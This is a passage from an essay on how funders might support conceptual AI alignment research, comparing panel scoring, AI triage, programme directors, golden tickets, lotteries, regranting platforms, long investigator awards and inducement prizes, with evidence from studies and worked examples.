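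Some funders are responding by using AI to read the applications. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed that CRANE, a British research network, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before anyone read them. CRANE agreed to reassess every application after academics protested, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

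Yusuf's results suggest that AI scores contain some information. The best of six openly available models had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with panel members was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 among panel members. Yusuf concludes that AI could help identify the weakest proposals or replace one early reviewer, but not the final panel. The models were small, so stronger ones may well come closer to human scores.

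Closer agreement with human reviewers isn't necessarily an improvement. If people mark down very novel proposals, an AI reviewer that reproduces their scores will too, and it can do so across thousands of proposals at once. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency that supports CRANE, plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions its panels made. That trial can show whether AI would have chosen the same projects, but not whether the panels chose well.

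UKRI is also introducing interviews for higher-risk awards, and these look more promising for conceptual research. A reviewer who doubts a definition can give the applicant a counterexample and see how they respond. An hour of questions should reveal more about a theorist's understanding than ten polished pages, even if the applicant has used AI to prepare. However, each interview also takes an hour of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer must be able to ask such questions.

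## Letting individuals or chance choose the grants

An interview might convince one reviewer that a theorist has found a better definition of a goal. On an ordinary panel, that reviewer still has to persuade the others. Some funders instead let one well-informed person overrule the scores. Others draw lots among the better proposals, because they accept that scores can't rank those reliably.

### What an average hides

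As the earlier example of three reviewers showed, averaging scores can reject a theory that most reviewers prefer. A theory that splits reviewers evenly can also lose to a proposal that excites nobody. If four reviewers give the theory 9, 9, 3 and 3 out of 10, and an extension of a familiar method 7, 7, 6 and 6, the extension wins by 6.5 to 6. The theory would only have tied if both its supporters had given it a 10. The higher the average score a funder requires, the more it limits its choice to proposals that no reviewer dislikes.

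Averaging makes sense if each score is the proposal's true quality plus a random error, because the errors partly cancel. It works less well if a few successes account for most of the value. Suppose one of the four reviewers is right about each proposal, and we can't tell which. A project that deserves a 9 is worth 20 to the funder, a 7 is worth 3, a 6 is worth 2 and a 3 is worth nothing. The theory is then worth (20 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 10 on average, and the extension (3 + 3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.5. These values are invented, but anyone who hopes for rare breakthroughs assumes something similar.

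But disagreement among reviewers isn't a reliable sign of originality. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. Some reviewers may score a proposal low because they noticed a mistake that the others missed.

### Programme directors who can overrule reviewers

The US energy research agency ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals but leaves the choice to a programme director. Each director is a technical expert on a three-year term who designs a programme around a target, invites proposals, and reads the reviews and the applicants' replies. The director then recommends a list, which the head of the agency nearly always accepts. Because directors can't make a career at the agency, they have little reason to build up a record of safe choices. ARPA-E took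 the idea of leaving the choice to one person from the defence agency DARPA, whose programme managers can fund projects without asking for outside reviews.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number from the top of the ranking. A car battery programme that funded 9 of 74 proposals, for example, would have funded the 9 ranked highest. Of 165 completed projects, which received $393 million in total, 55% would not have been funded under the ranking. If directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been about 69%.

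The directors tended to prefer proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. Each extra point on a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of funding, while the lowest score had no clear association with funding. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score, though only 2% of reviews used the word. These are correlations, and directors may have been responding to something in the proposals that the scores and comments don't capture.

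Three-quarters of the projects produced a paper, a patent application or some commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects with low average scores were 4 percentage points more likely than the others to produce at least one of these, but the margin of error runs from about 10 points less likely to 18 points more. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer did somewhat worse, and were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what would have come of the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. They also stopped counting papers and patents at the end of 2015, when the oldest projects were about six years old.

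So the evidence shows that directors chose differently from reviewers without obviously worse short-term results, but not that they chose better. They also had the advantage of measurable targets, which a funder of alignment theory lacks. The battery programme aimed for systems that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost about $250 per kilowatt-hour, at a time when the usual price was $800 to $1,200. Its director had to judge which approach might meet those targets, but anyone could check afterwards whether it had.

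### One decisive vote for each reviewer

A golden ticket gives less discretion to more people. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes its use in the Villum Experiment programme, which a Danish foundation started in 2017. Reviewers score anonymous applications independently, and each can pick one to support whatever the others think. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, recommends the ticket for proposals that a reviewer finds exceptionally promising but fears colleagues will overlook. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

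Reviewers would often have a use for a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded without the others' agreement. Wang found that in part of a Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary. But the published study of Villum's golden ticket scheme covers how grantees saw the risks of their work, and doesn't measure what the tickets achieved.

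Wang therefore simulated the choice using 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes individual reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. For each year, Wang selected a number of rejected papers equal to 10% of those accepted, then checked how often other researchers cited them over the following two years. The table compares a random draw with four other ways of selecting the papers.

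| Rule for rescuing papers | Gain in citation percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | +4.1 to +8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | +3.6 to +8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.0 |

For the last rule, Wang took the gap between a paper's two highest scores and adjusted it for the average score and the number of reviewers. Wang also paired papers that had the same average but differed in whether any reviewer scored them above the acceptance bar. Across the 698 pairs, the difference in citations was close to zero, so one reviewer's enthusiasm seemed to add nothing to what the average already showed.

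This is a problem for the idea behind golden tickets, but the lone-supporter rule is an odd way to model a reviewer with a ticket. Under that rule, the theory with scores of 9, 9, 3 and 3 has no lone supporter, because its top two scores are equal. A reviewer with one ticket would probably use it on a favourite, which is closer to picking the highest single score, and that method worked almost as well as the average. Reviewers may also know things that their scores don't show, and having only one ticket would make them think harder about how to use it.

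Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the eligible rejected papers. Average citations are also a poor measure of the rare successes that golden tickets are meant to fund. Still, a funder with money for a few extra grants could simply fund the proposals just below the funding cutoff, and advocates of golden tickets should have to show that the tickets do better than this.

### Drawing lots above a quality bar

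Funding lotteries that start with a quality check are also called partial lotteries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a common version, in which the best proposals win automatically, the worst lose, and those in the middle have equal chances. Some funders instead enter every proposal above a single bar into the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this lets a proposal lose to a clearly weaker one.

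The main argument for a lottery is that the usual process already depends on luck. Wang cites an analysis of 620 funded Australian grants, which estimated that 59% would sometimes have been rejected if different reviewers had scored them. Rachel Heyard and colleagues found that rankings of Swiss grant proposals near the funding line were too uncertain to justify a sharp cut-off, and proposed drawing lots only among those proposals.

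Since 2022 the British Academy has used a lottery to award small grants in the humanities and social sciences, worth up to about £10,000. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw picks the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* show that non-white researchers made up 25% of applicants but only 19% of winners before the change, and 35% and 34% after it.

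Those two shares should be close if the draw is fair and the quality check is unbiased. The growth in applications, however, gave the Fellows more to check. If the number of grants stayed the same, it also cut each applicant's chance of winning by about two-fifths. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know what research the winners will produce.

The Volkswagen Foundation compared selection by jury and by lottery in its "Experiment!" programme, which made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications. A jury that didn't know the applicants' names picked some winners, and a lottery picked others from the proposals the jury thought fundable. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, the two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. The funded projects also included more women, early-career researchers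 and minority subjects. The similar outcomes suggest that the jury could recognise fundable proposals but couldn't choose among them much better than chance. However, the account comes from the foundation's own presentation and gives no figures for the outputs.

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme identifies proposals that its reviewers disagree about. Two board members score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5. If the average is below 4 but the scores are more than two points apart, such as 5 and 2, the proposal goes into a separate group. In one recent call, this group contained about 10 of 220 proposals. They get a further review only if a member of the international jury volunteers, as do proposals that both board members disliked. The jury then chooses some winners, and the board draws a similar number by lot from the others that the jury judged worthy of funding.

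*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) covers the 1,135 applications and 107 awards so far. After their awards, winners combined fields in more novel ways than unfunded applicants. Citations to their work also varied more than citations to work funded by the fund's ordinary grants, as expected of riskier projects. About a fifth of winners said their original approach had failed, but most winners reported useful insights.

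In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre also reports that applicants' past citations mattered less, and novelty more, than in ordinary grants, and attributes this to the lottery. But the programme hides applicants' names, which would reduce the influence of a citation record even without a lottery. It also offers small grants and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, so people with unusual ideas may be more likely to apply.

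A lottery also creates a fair comparison group, made up of the applicants who lose the draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the draws as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the plausible range is 0.67 to 1.39, so a grant could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The trial compares having a grant with not having one, so it doesn't show whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel.

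UK AISI could have run a similar trial with its Alignment Project by drawing lots among the borderline proposals on its shortlist of 101. But if 88 medical researchers were too few to give a clear answer, a few dozen alignment theorists would be too, especially since a count of their papers would be a poor measure of their progress.

### Regranting and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

AI safety funders have mostly preferred individual judgement to chance. Manifund has run a regranting programme since 2023, and many of its regrantors are researchers. They were among the first funders of Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop. A regrantor who already understands an idea like this can fund it before the applicants have results.

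The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgements of several panel members, called recommenders, without averaging them. Each recommender states how much value they see in each further dollar to a project. One might say that the first $50,000 for a theorist is worth 10 points per dollar, the next $50,000 is worth 4, and $100,000 for a benchmark is worth 6. That recommender's money goes first to the theorist, then to the benchmark, then back to the theorist. An algorithm takes turns distributing money on behalf of each recommender, so one person's low opinion doesn't cancel another's high one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Before deciding, the funders can simulate what would happen if they gave some recommenders more influence than others.

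Applicants normally need a quick "speculation grant" from one individual before the panel considers them on equal terms, although recommenders can make exceptions. Recommenders also must look at every application, at least briefly.

### An allocation at Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that drops both requirements. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Evaluators on the platform can stick to subjects they know, so a specialist in agent foundations doesn't have to compare a definition of agency with a plan for AI policy. Funders can choose projects themselves or let evaluators choose for them.

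Suppose two funders, Ana and Bo, have $240,000 and $160,000. Both want one evaluator, Carol, to direct $300,000 before a second, David, directs anything. They split the $300,000 in proportion to their budgets, so Ana gives Carol $180,000 and Bo gives her $120,000. David directs the remaining $100,000.

Carol wants to give up to $100,000 to a theory project and the rest to a benchmark. David wants to give up to $150,000 to the theory project and then support a student. They split the first $100,000 for theory three to one, in proportion to the money they each direct, and David pays for the next $50,000 alone.

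| Grant | From Carol's budget | From David's budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project, first $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Theory project, next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Benchmark | $225,000 | $0 | $225,000 |
| Student | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Ana and Bo also pay fees of 5%, or $20,000. The evaluators get $8,000 of this and the platform gets $12,000.

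If Carol thought the theory project was worthless, David could still give it his whole $100,000, because nobody on the platform can block another person's grant. The project would lose a third of its money, but it might have lost all of it if a panel had averaged their opinions.

The rule for sharing costs can also reward evaluators for leaving out projects they support. By default, evaluators can see each other's priorities. If David saw that Carol planned to fund the theory project, he might leave it off his own list. Carol would then pay the full $100,000, and David would have $100,000 for students instead of $25,000. The theory project would end up with $50,000 less, although both evaluators wanted it to succeed. Lightcone Commons accepts that its algorithm isn't perfect but calls it "good enough".

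Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and by November the platform had decided the grants. It plans a round every three months. Between rounds, funders can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, which is a form of regranting. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into that person's budget.

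This repayment lets a good regrantor keep making grants, but it also favours projects that the other evaluators will like. Someone who backs a theorist nobody else understands will run out of money first. Habryka encourages funders to top up the budgets of people whose grants turn out well, which would help if funders could tell which grants had turned out well.

### Conflicts of interest, blind spots and follow-up

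AI safety has only a few dozen professional grantmakers, so the person who understands a theorist's work best may well be a friend or former colleague. Excluding such people would remove much of the knowledge that makes individual choice attractive. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications and passed over some good ideas because of complicated conflicts of interest.

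Lightcone Commons also gives evaluators a financial interest by paying them 2% of the money they direct. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000 whether or not the grants achieve anything. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, evaluators are paid for the measured task of attracting funders rather than the unmeasured task of choosing grants well. The payment rewards good choices only to the extent that funders can recognise them.

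Having several grantmakers also doesn't help much if they all think alike. Suppose each of five has a 30% chance of seeing the value of an unusual idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they learned the subject from the same people and share the same assumptions, it may be little more than 30%. Habryka personally selects most evaluators, so their variety depends heavily on his contacts. Independence also makes it more likely that someone will fund a worthless project. If each of the five has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

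A panel can make such mistakes too, but its members usually have to give each other reasons. Habryka encourages but does not require evaluators to explain their choices, and lets them use pseudonyms. Funders can still move their money to someone else in the next round, but to do that sensibly they need to know how earlier grants turned out. A three-month cycle is far too short to show whether a theory was any good.

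Follow-up on grants is patchy even when funders ask for updates. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collected reports from two groups of grantees, but many had not replied, partly because the request had gone to their spam folders. Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores* gives one judge's view of an earlier round of small grants for forecasting projects, in which three projects accounted for almost all the value. The judge had thought one of them very promising, but had expected another never to launch and had suspected the third might be a scam. The judge soon learned of these mistakes because people can start using a forecasting website within months, whereas a grantmaker who turns down a good theory of agency may never learn of the mistake.

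## Investigator awards: long funding for people

Investigator awards rely on a grantmaker's judgement of which theorists are worth backing. A grantmaker may be able to judge this even without knowing which theory of agency is right. The economic argument for giving a person long funding and the freedom to change plans comes from a simple model of when it is worth trying something new.

### A known method and a new one

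*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and chooses a method in each. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, while a new one is equally likely to work 80% of the time or never. The new method then has a 40% chance of success at first, which rises to 80% after a first success. After a failure, the researcher returns to the known method.

Using the known method twice yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 successes on average. Exploring yields

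0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02.

The researcher loses 0.10 in the first period by using a method that is probably worse, and gains 0.12 in the second from what the attempt revealed. But if the funder stops paying after a first failure, the known method yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 and the new one 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. The researcher should now use the known method, although both methods are as good as before.

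Freedom to change plans matters, as well as time. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) extended the model to a grant that ties the researcher to one project. A researcher who discovers that the new method doesn't work has to keep using it, so exploring yields only 0.80.

| Terms of the funding | Known method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods, free to switch | 1.00 | 1.02 |
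| Two periods, tied to one method | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Funding stops after a first failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A longer horizon makes exploring more attractive because the researcher has more time to use any good method they find. With ten periods and freedom to switch methods, exploring yields 5.98 successes, compared with 5.00 without exploring.

Manso also worked out how to pay someone to explore. The best contract tolerates early failure and rewards later success, so a person who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. According to *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), even a person who fails twice may earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. The example helps to explain why. A researcher who explores has a success followed by a failure only 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2), while one who plays safe has that record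 25% of the time, so rewarding it would mostly reward caution. Two failures are slightly more common among researchers who explore (30%) than among those who play safe (25%).

Somebody who does no work also fails twice. Manso therefore found that the threat of dismissal could help or hurt exploration, because it discourages idleness but also pushes people towards the known method.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all profits, and some a share of profits from the second half only. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those paid from second-half profits ended with the best location, compared with 60% on the fixed wage and 40% on a share of all profits.

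A lemonade seller soon sees how many cups a new location sells. In the model, researchers likewise learn after one period whether the new method worked, and Manso found that timely feedback was essential for exploration. But theorists can wait years to learn whether a definition is useful, so long funding for conceptual research would work better if people who understand the research criticized it regularly.

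### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi later wrote that if he had not produced good data in time, his NIH funding would have come to "an abrupt end".

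Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH grantees with scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who were freer to take such gambles. The institute, an American non-profit, pays selected biomedical researchers to work at their own universities. The table shows how its terms differed from those of R01 grants in the period they studied.

| | NIH R01 grant | Howard Hughes investigator |
|---|---|---|
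| Funder chooses | A project | A person |
| Typical length | 3 to 5 years | 5 years, usually renewed at least once |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a refusal to renew | Funding stops | Two years of phase-down funding |
| Evidence for renewal | A long list of the team's achievements | Five papers and a short research plan |
| Feedback | Written comments of uneven quality | Questions from leading scientists, and annual meetings |

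The limit of five papers makes counting publications pointless. Investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, so they had to leave most of them out, and an extra minor paper could not help. The limit also lets the panel read every paper it receives. The review took six weeks and ended with an oral defence before eminent scientists from outside the institute. A funder of alignment theory could copy the five-paper limit at almost no cost.

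Hughes treated early results much as Manso's model implies it should. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. An investigator's publications had no clear connection with the first decision. At the second, each extra paper in the top 1% by citations was associated with about a five percentage point higher chance of renewal, twice the increase for an extra paper of any kind. These estimates come from only 71 investigators at the first review and 60 at the second.

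The main comparison is between 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed from 1993 to 1995 and a control group of 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mainly on the NIH. Before their appointment, the Hughes investigators already averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the control group.

To make the groups more alike, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance *p* of a Hughes appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They weighted each prize winner by *p*/(1 − *p*). A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance has a weight of 0.11, so the prize winners who most resemble investigators count most. They dropped 49 people with no good counterpart in the other group. Their preferred method compared how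 much each group's output changed after the appointments, which also removes any fixed difference in ability.

| Method | All papers | Papers in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of the groups | +52% | +162% |
| Weighted comparison of the groups | +25% | +126% |
| Change over time, unweighted | +19% | +43% |
| Change over time, weighted (preferred) | +39% | +96% |

The estimated effect is positive under every method, but its size is very uncertain. Even under the preferred method, the 95% range for top-1% papers is about +23% to +215%.

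Investigators also failed more often. They published 35% more papers that were cited less, for their year, than their own least-cited earlier paper. The keywords of investigators' papers overlapped less with those of their previous work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers. The keywords were also slightly newer, by an estimated 2.7% of an average age of about 23 years, or roughly seven months.

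For three years after the appointments, the weighted groups had almost the same output. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who reviewed the programme at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that it had no effect.

### Did the awards cause the difference?

Hughes's jury read nominees' work closely and considered their plans, so it may have chosen investigators partly for promise that no database records. José Luis Ricón notes on the blog Nintil that the model used for the weights explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. He compares the problem with picking fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with high returns were skilled and others were lucky, and the skilled ones do better afterwards even if nobody treats the two groups differently. Similarly, the prize winners who looked most like investigators on paper may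 have included more lucky people than the investigators did.

In raw counts, investigators had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the average prize winner before their appointments and 3.0 times as many in the years afterwards. This 30% increase in their relative advantage is well below the adjusted estimate of 96%, which gives some idea of how much that estimate depends on the adjustments.

Azoulay and colleagues see the extra flops as evidence against simple selection, because a jury that only picked future stars would not be expected to pick more flops. The argument is reasonable, but investigators also published more papers of every kind. In the weighted comparison used to estimate flops, they had about 25% more papers and 37% more flops, so most of the extra flops could come from publishing more papers.

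They also note that bold scientists could not apply on their own, because universities nominated the candidates and had few places. Ricón replies that a university that knew what Hughes liked would have nominated its bold scientists. The slow divergence after appointment could mean that people needed time to start new work, or that the jury could predict scientists' work unusually far ahead.

Even if the award caused the difference, the length of the funding may not have been the reason. Investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They may also have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 controls trained 90. Prestige seems to matter less. In a separate study, Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found that an investigator's appointment had a very modest effect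 on citations to their old papers, for which only the author's status had changed.

The award probably helped, since the changes in research direction are hard to attribute to money alone, but the 96% figure is too fragile for a funder to rely on. Ricón adds that the NIH has since lengthened its grants, and that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less, so the contrast with Hughes has narrowed.

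Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the programme would work as well if it funded many more people. It admits only exceptional scientists, and its detailed feedback takes time from other exceptional scientists. A public agency also has to spread its money among institutions and defend its choices to politicians, and those choices are easier to defend when it can point to a project.

### Other evidence on freedom and security

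The NIH's own award for people, the Director's Pioneer Award, lasts up to five years. According to Ricón's account on Nintil, evaluators compared the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with Hughes investigators, unsuccessful finalists and similar researchers on ordinary R01 grants. They asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 highly cited papers, so the evidence doesn't rest on citations alone. Pioneers and Hughes investigators did about equally well. Both did better than the finalists, who did better than the R01 grantees. About three-quarters of the Pioneers' papers got ratings that only a quarter of the R01 grantees' papers reached.

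But Pioneers cost more. The NIH could have funded about twice as many papers by spending the same money on randomly chosen R01 grants, and those papers would usually have had more citations in total. This is a strong objection if the funder wants a large body of sound work, but not if it wants a few exceptional ideas. The evaluators did not report the number of exceptional papers per dollar.

About 80% of unsuccessful applicants still pursued their proposed research at least in part, with other grants or without any, so the award seems to have had less effect on which ideas got tested than a list of its successes would imply. Of 21 Pioneers interviewed, seven said they had changed their plans and six thought their project had failed, which suggests that winners did use their freedom.

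Secure funding can also come with a job. Japanese professors have traditionally received block funding, a modest research allowance that doesn't depend on a proposal, and they can also compete for project grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh, in *Funding model and creativity in science*, surveyed the scientists behind 1,399 papers from 2001 to 2006 and measured each paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were. Papers that got at least a quarter of their funding from outside the institution scored 0.35 points higher than the rest, about a sixth of a standard deviation, which contradicts the simple view that competition reduces novelty.

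The average combines opposite results by rank and by gender. Competitive funding was associated with 0.60 points more novelty among senior researchers, but 0.34 points less among assistant professors. It was associated with 0.40 points more among men and 0.55 less among women, although women led only 5% of the papers. The gap between junior and senior researchers was largest in projects that had departed from their original plan, perhaps because junior grantees felt less free to change what they had promised. These are correlations, and the three researchers admit that separating the effect of the money from the choice of projects takes "perhaps heroic assumptions".

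In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered 4,175 American professors imaginary grants, randomly varying the terms from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. They asked the professors for the two most important changes each grant would allow. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed but, on average, no more willing to take risks. Tenured professors were the exception. Doubling a grant's length raised their interest in riskier projects by about seven percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure, probably because those without tenure face a tenure decision before a long grant would produce results.

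Professors also place little value on extra time. They would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, when the average grant on offer was nearly $800,000. In 2015 the NIH introduced an award called MIRA that offered more time and flexibility for less money. These figures suggest that such an offer would appeal to an unusual minority, which might be useful if those people have difficult ideas that take a long time to develop.

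Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start new ones. A small, long grant may therefore best suit a theorist who needs little beyond a salary, but American funders rarely make such grants. Under 1.5% of about 222,000 grants to major universities lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. Much federal research money still goes to relatively small grants for specific projects, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

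Myers and Tham's survey asked about imaginary grants, which makes it a weak test, and only 3.3% of the professors they emailed completed it. Myers told Nature that funders would have to vary real grants to see whether the findings hold.

Scientists who have experienced flexible funding are more enthusiastic about it. Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison started in 2020, quickly funded Covid-19 research. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports the organisers' later poll of 81 recipients. Of these, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 64% said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant.

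The 78% is striking because these scientists had already won grants for what they were doing. But it measures what they wanted to work on, not whether the results would be better. Recipients also had reason to praise a programme that had paid them. Their complaint about applications may not be typical, since the professors in Myers and Tham's survey spent an average of 9% of their time raising money. Myers (2022) found in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that scientists who spent more time on fundraising did not spend significantly less time on research. Writing a proposal may be partly a way of working out what research to do.

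### Long funding for alignment theorists

Alignment funders offer individuals little of this kind of security. A MATS fellowship lasts about three months, with a possible extension. The Long-Term Future Fund paid one researcher for two years, but six months at a time. The university teams that DARPA and the National Science Foundation support get one year of funding. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, announced fellowships that would pay PhD students for five years and postdoctoral researchers for up to three, one year at a time.

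Of these schemes, only the PhD fellowship promised more than two years from the start, but a student still has to satisfy a supervisor. AI companies offer researchers permanent jobs, but the employer can change what they work on. If the results from American professors carry over, lengthening a grant may not make a theorist bolder, because few alignment theorists have a tenured post to fall back on, and those without one would spend the last years of the grant preparing for the next application. A guaranteed phase-down like the one at Hughes would help, as would a post at an institute with core funding.

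Money is not the main obstacle. If a theorist costs $150,000 a year, a seven-year award costs $1.05 million, about what Ricón estimates Hughes spends on one investigator in a single year. Ten such awards would cost little more than Coefficient Giving's grant towards Tsimerman's institute.

Time is a more serious objection. The Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, and some funders expect AI systems to become dangerous sooner than that. In Manso's example, someone with only one period left should use the known method, which has a 0.5 chance of success, rather than the new one, which has a 0.4 chance. But this changes if other people can use the discovery. Suppose one of ten researchers explores for the first of two periods, and the other nine adopt the new method only if it works. The group's expected number of successes over both periods rises from 10.0 to 11.1. A funder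 who cares about the whole field should want more exploration than a researcher would choose alone, even when time is short.

Choosing the people is harder. Hughes looked for scientists who had already published an important paper without their former supervisor, and its investigators had an average of 33 papers when it appointed them. The prize juries chose earlier, within two years of a scientist's first independent post. Azoulay and colleagues excluded 45 of the 393 prize winners as too unlikely to get a Hughes appointment, mostly because they had not produced an influential paper since setting up a laboratory. The juries were experts in a large field and had plenty of publications to read, while a funder judging a newcomer to agent foundations may have only a few forum posts.

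Personal knowledge of a researcher can partly replace a track record. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme for over 20 years, advised his officers to talk with candidates in their laboratories and to build close relationships with shrewd scientists who would be frank about younger ones. Alignment is a small enough field for grantmakers to do this, but the method favours people their friends already know. Canada ended its seven-year Foundation Grants for health researchers because results were unequal by sex, subject and institution.

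A funder could instead start many people on short grants and stop funding most of them early. Ricón cites a mathematical model by Eeva Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which this produces the most breakthroughs. But the model assumes that the funding policy doesn't affect which projects are proposed, and Ricón objects that researchers won't propose slow projects if they expect to lose funding early. This scheme would repeat the selection that Wentworth describes in alignment.

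At the early review, a reviewer who wanted results would turn down Wentworth's Alice. Asking her why the obvious approaches fail could instead show that she understood the problem unusually well, which might be the best evidence available for giving her five more years.

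## Prizes for solved problems and for past work

Funders can only interview researchers they already know about, but an inducement prize doesn't require them to choose anyone in advance. The funder announces a target, a test of success and a sum of money, which goes to whoever passes the test. Anyone can enter, and entrants pay for their own research. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) recommends prizes for problems where it is hard to predict who will succeed but easy to check whether they have. Some conceptual alignment research fits that description. For example, nobody knows which mathematician will prove the next theorem about debate, but a computer can check a formal proof.

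### The cost of entering

Suppose a year's work on a theorem costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of success. A team working alone breaks even on average only if the prize is at least $200,000/0.05 = $4 million. If other teams compete, the prize has to be larger because one of them may finish first. The table assumes that each team has an independent 5% chance of success and that all successful teams are equally likely to be first.

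| Teams | Chance that anyone succeeds | Each team's chance of winning | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | $4.0 million |
| 5 | 23% | 4.5% | $4.4 million |
| 20 | 64% | 3.2% | $6.2 million |

With 20 teams, the funder has a 64% chance of paying $6.2 million, or $4 million on average, which is what the 20 teams spend. So a prize saves the funder money only if entrants have other reasons to take part, such as fame, or overestimate their chances. Otherwise the prize has to be large enough to cover the failed attempts too. OscarD adds that competing teams have a reason to hide partial results, so several may waste months on the same intermediate steps.

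The break-even figures also assume that entrants don't mind risk. A theorist with $400,000 in savings might think that halving their wealth would be as bad as doubling it would be good. Entering alone gives them a 19 in 20 chance of halving it, so a win would have to double it 19 times to compensate, which would take a prize of about $210 billion. A university or a rich backer could bear the risk more easily, but would first have to decide whether the theorist was worth backing, which is the decision the funder hoped to avoid.

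### Farm machines, clocks and spacecraft

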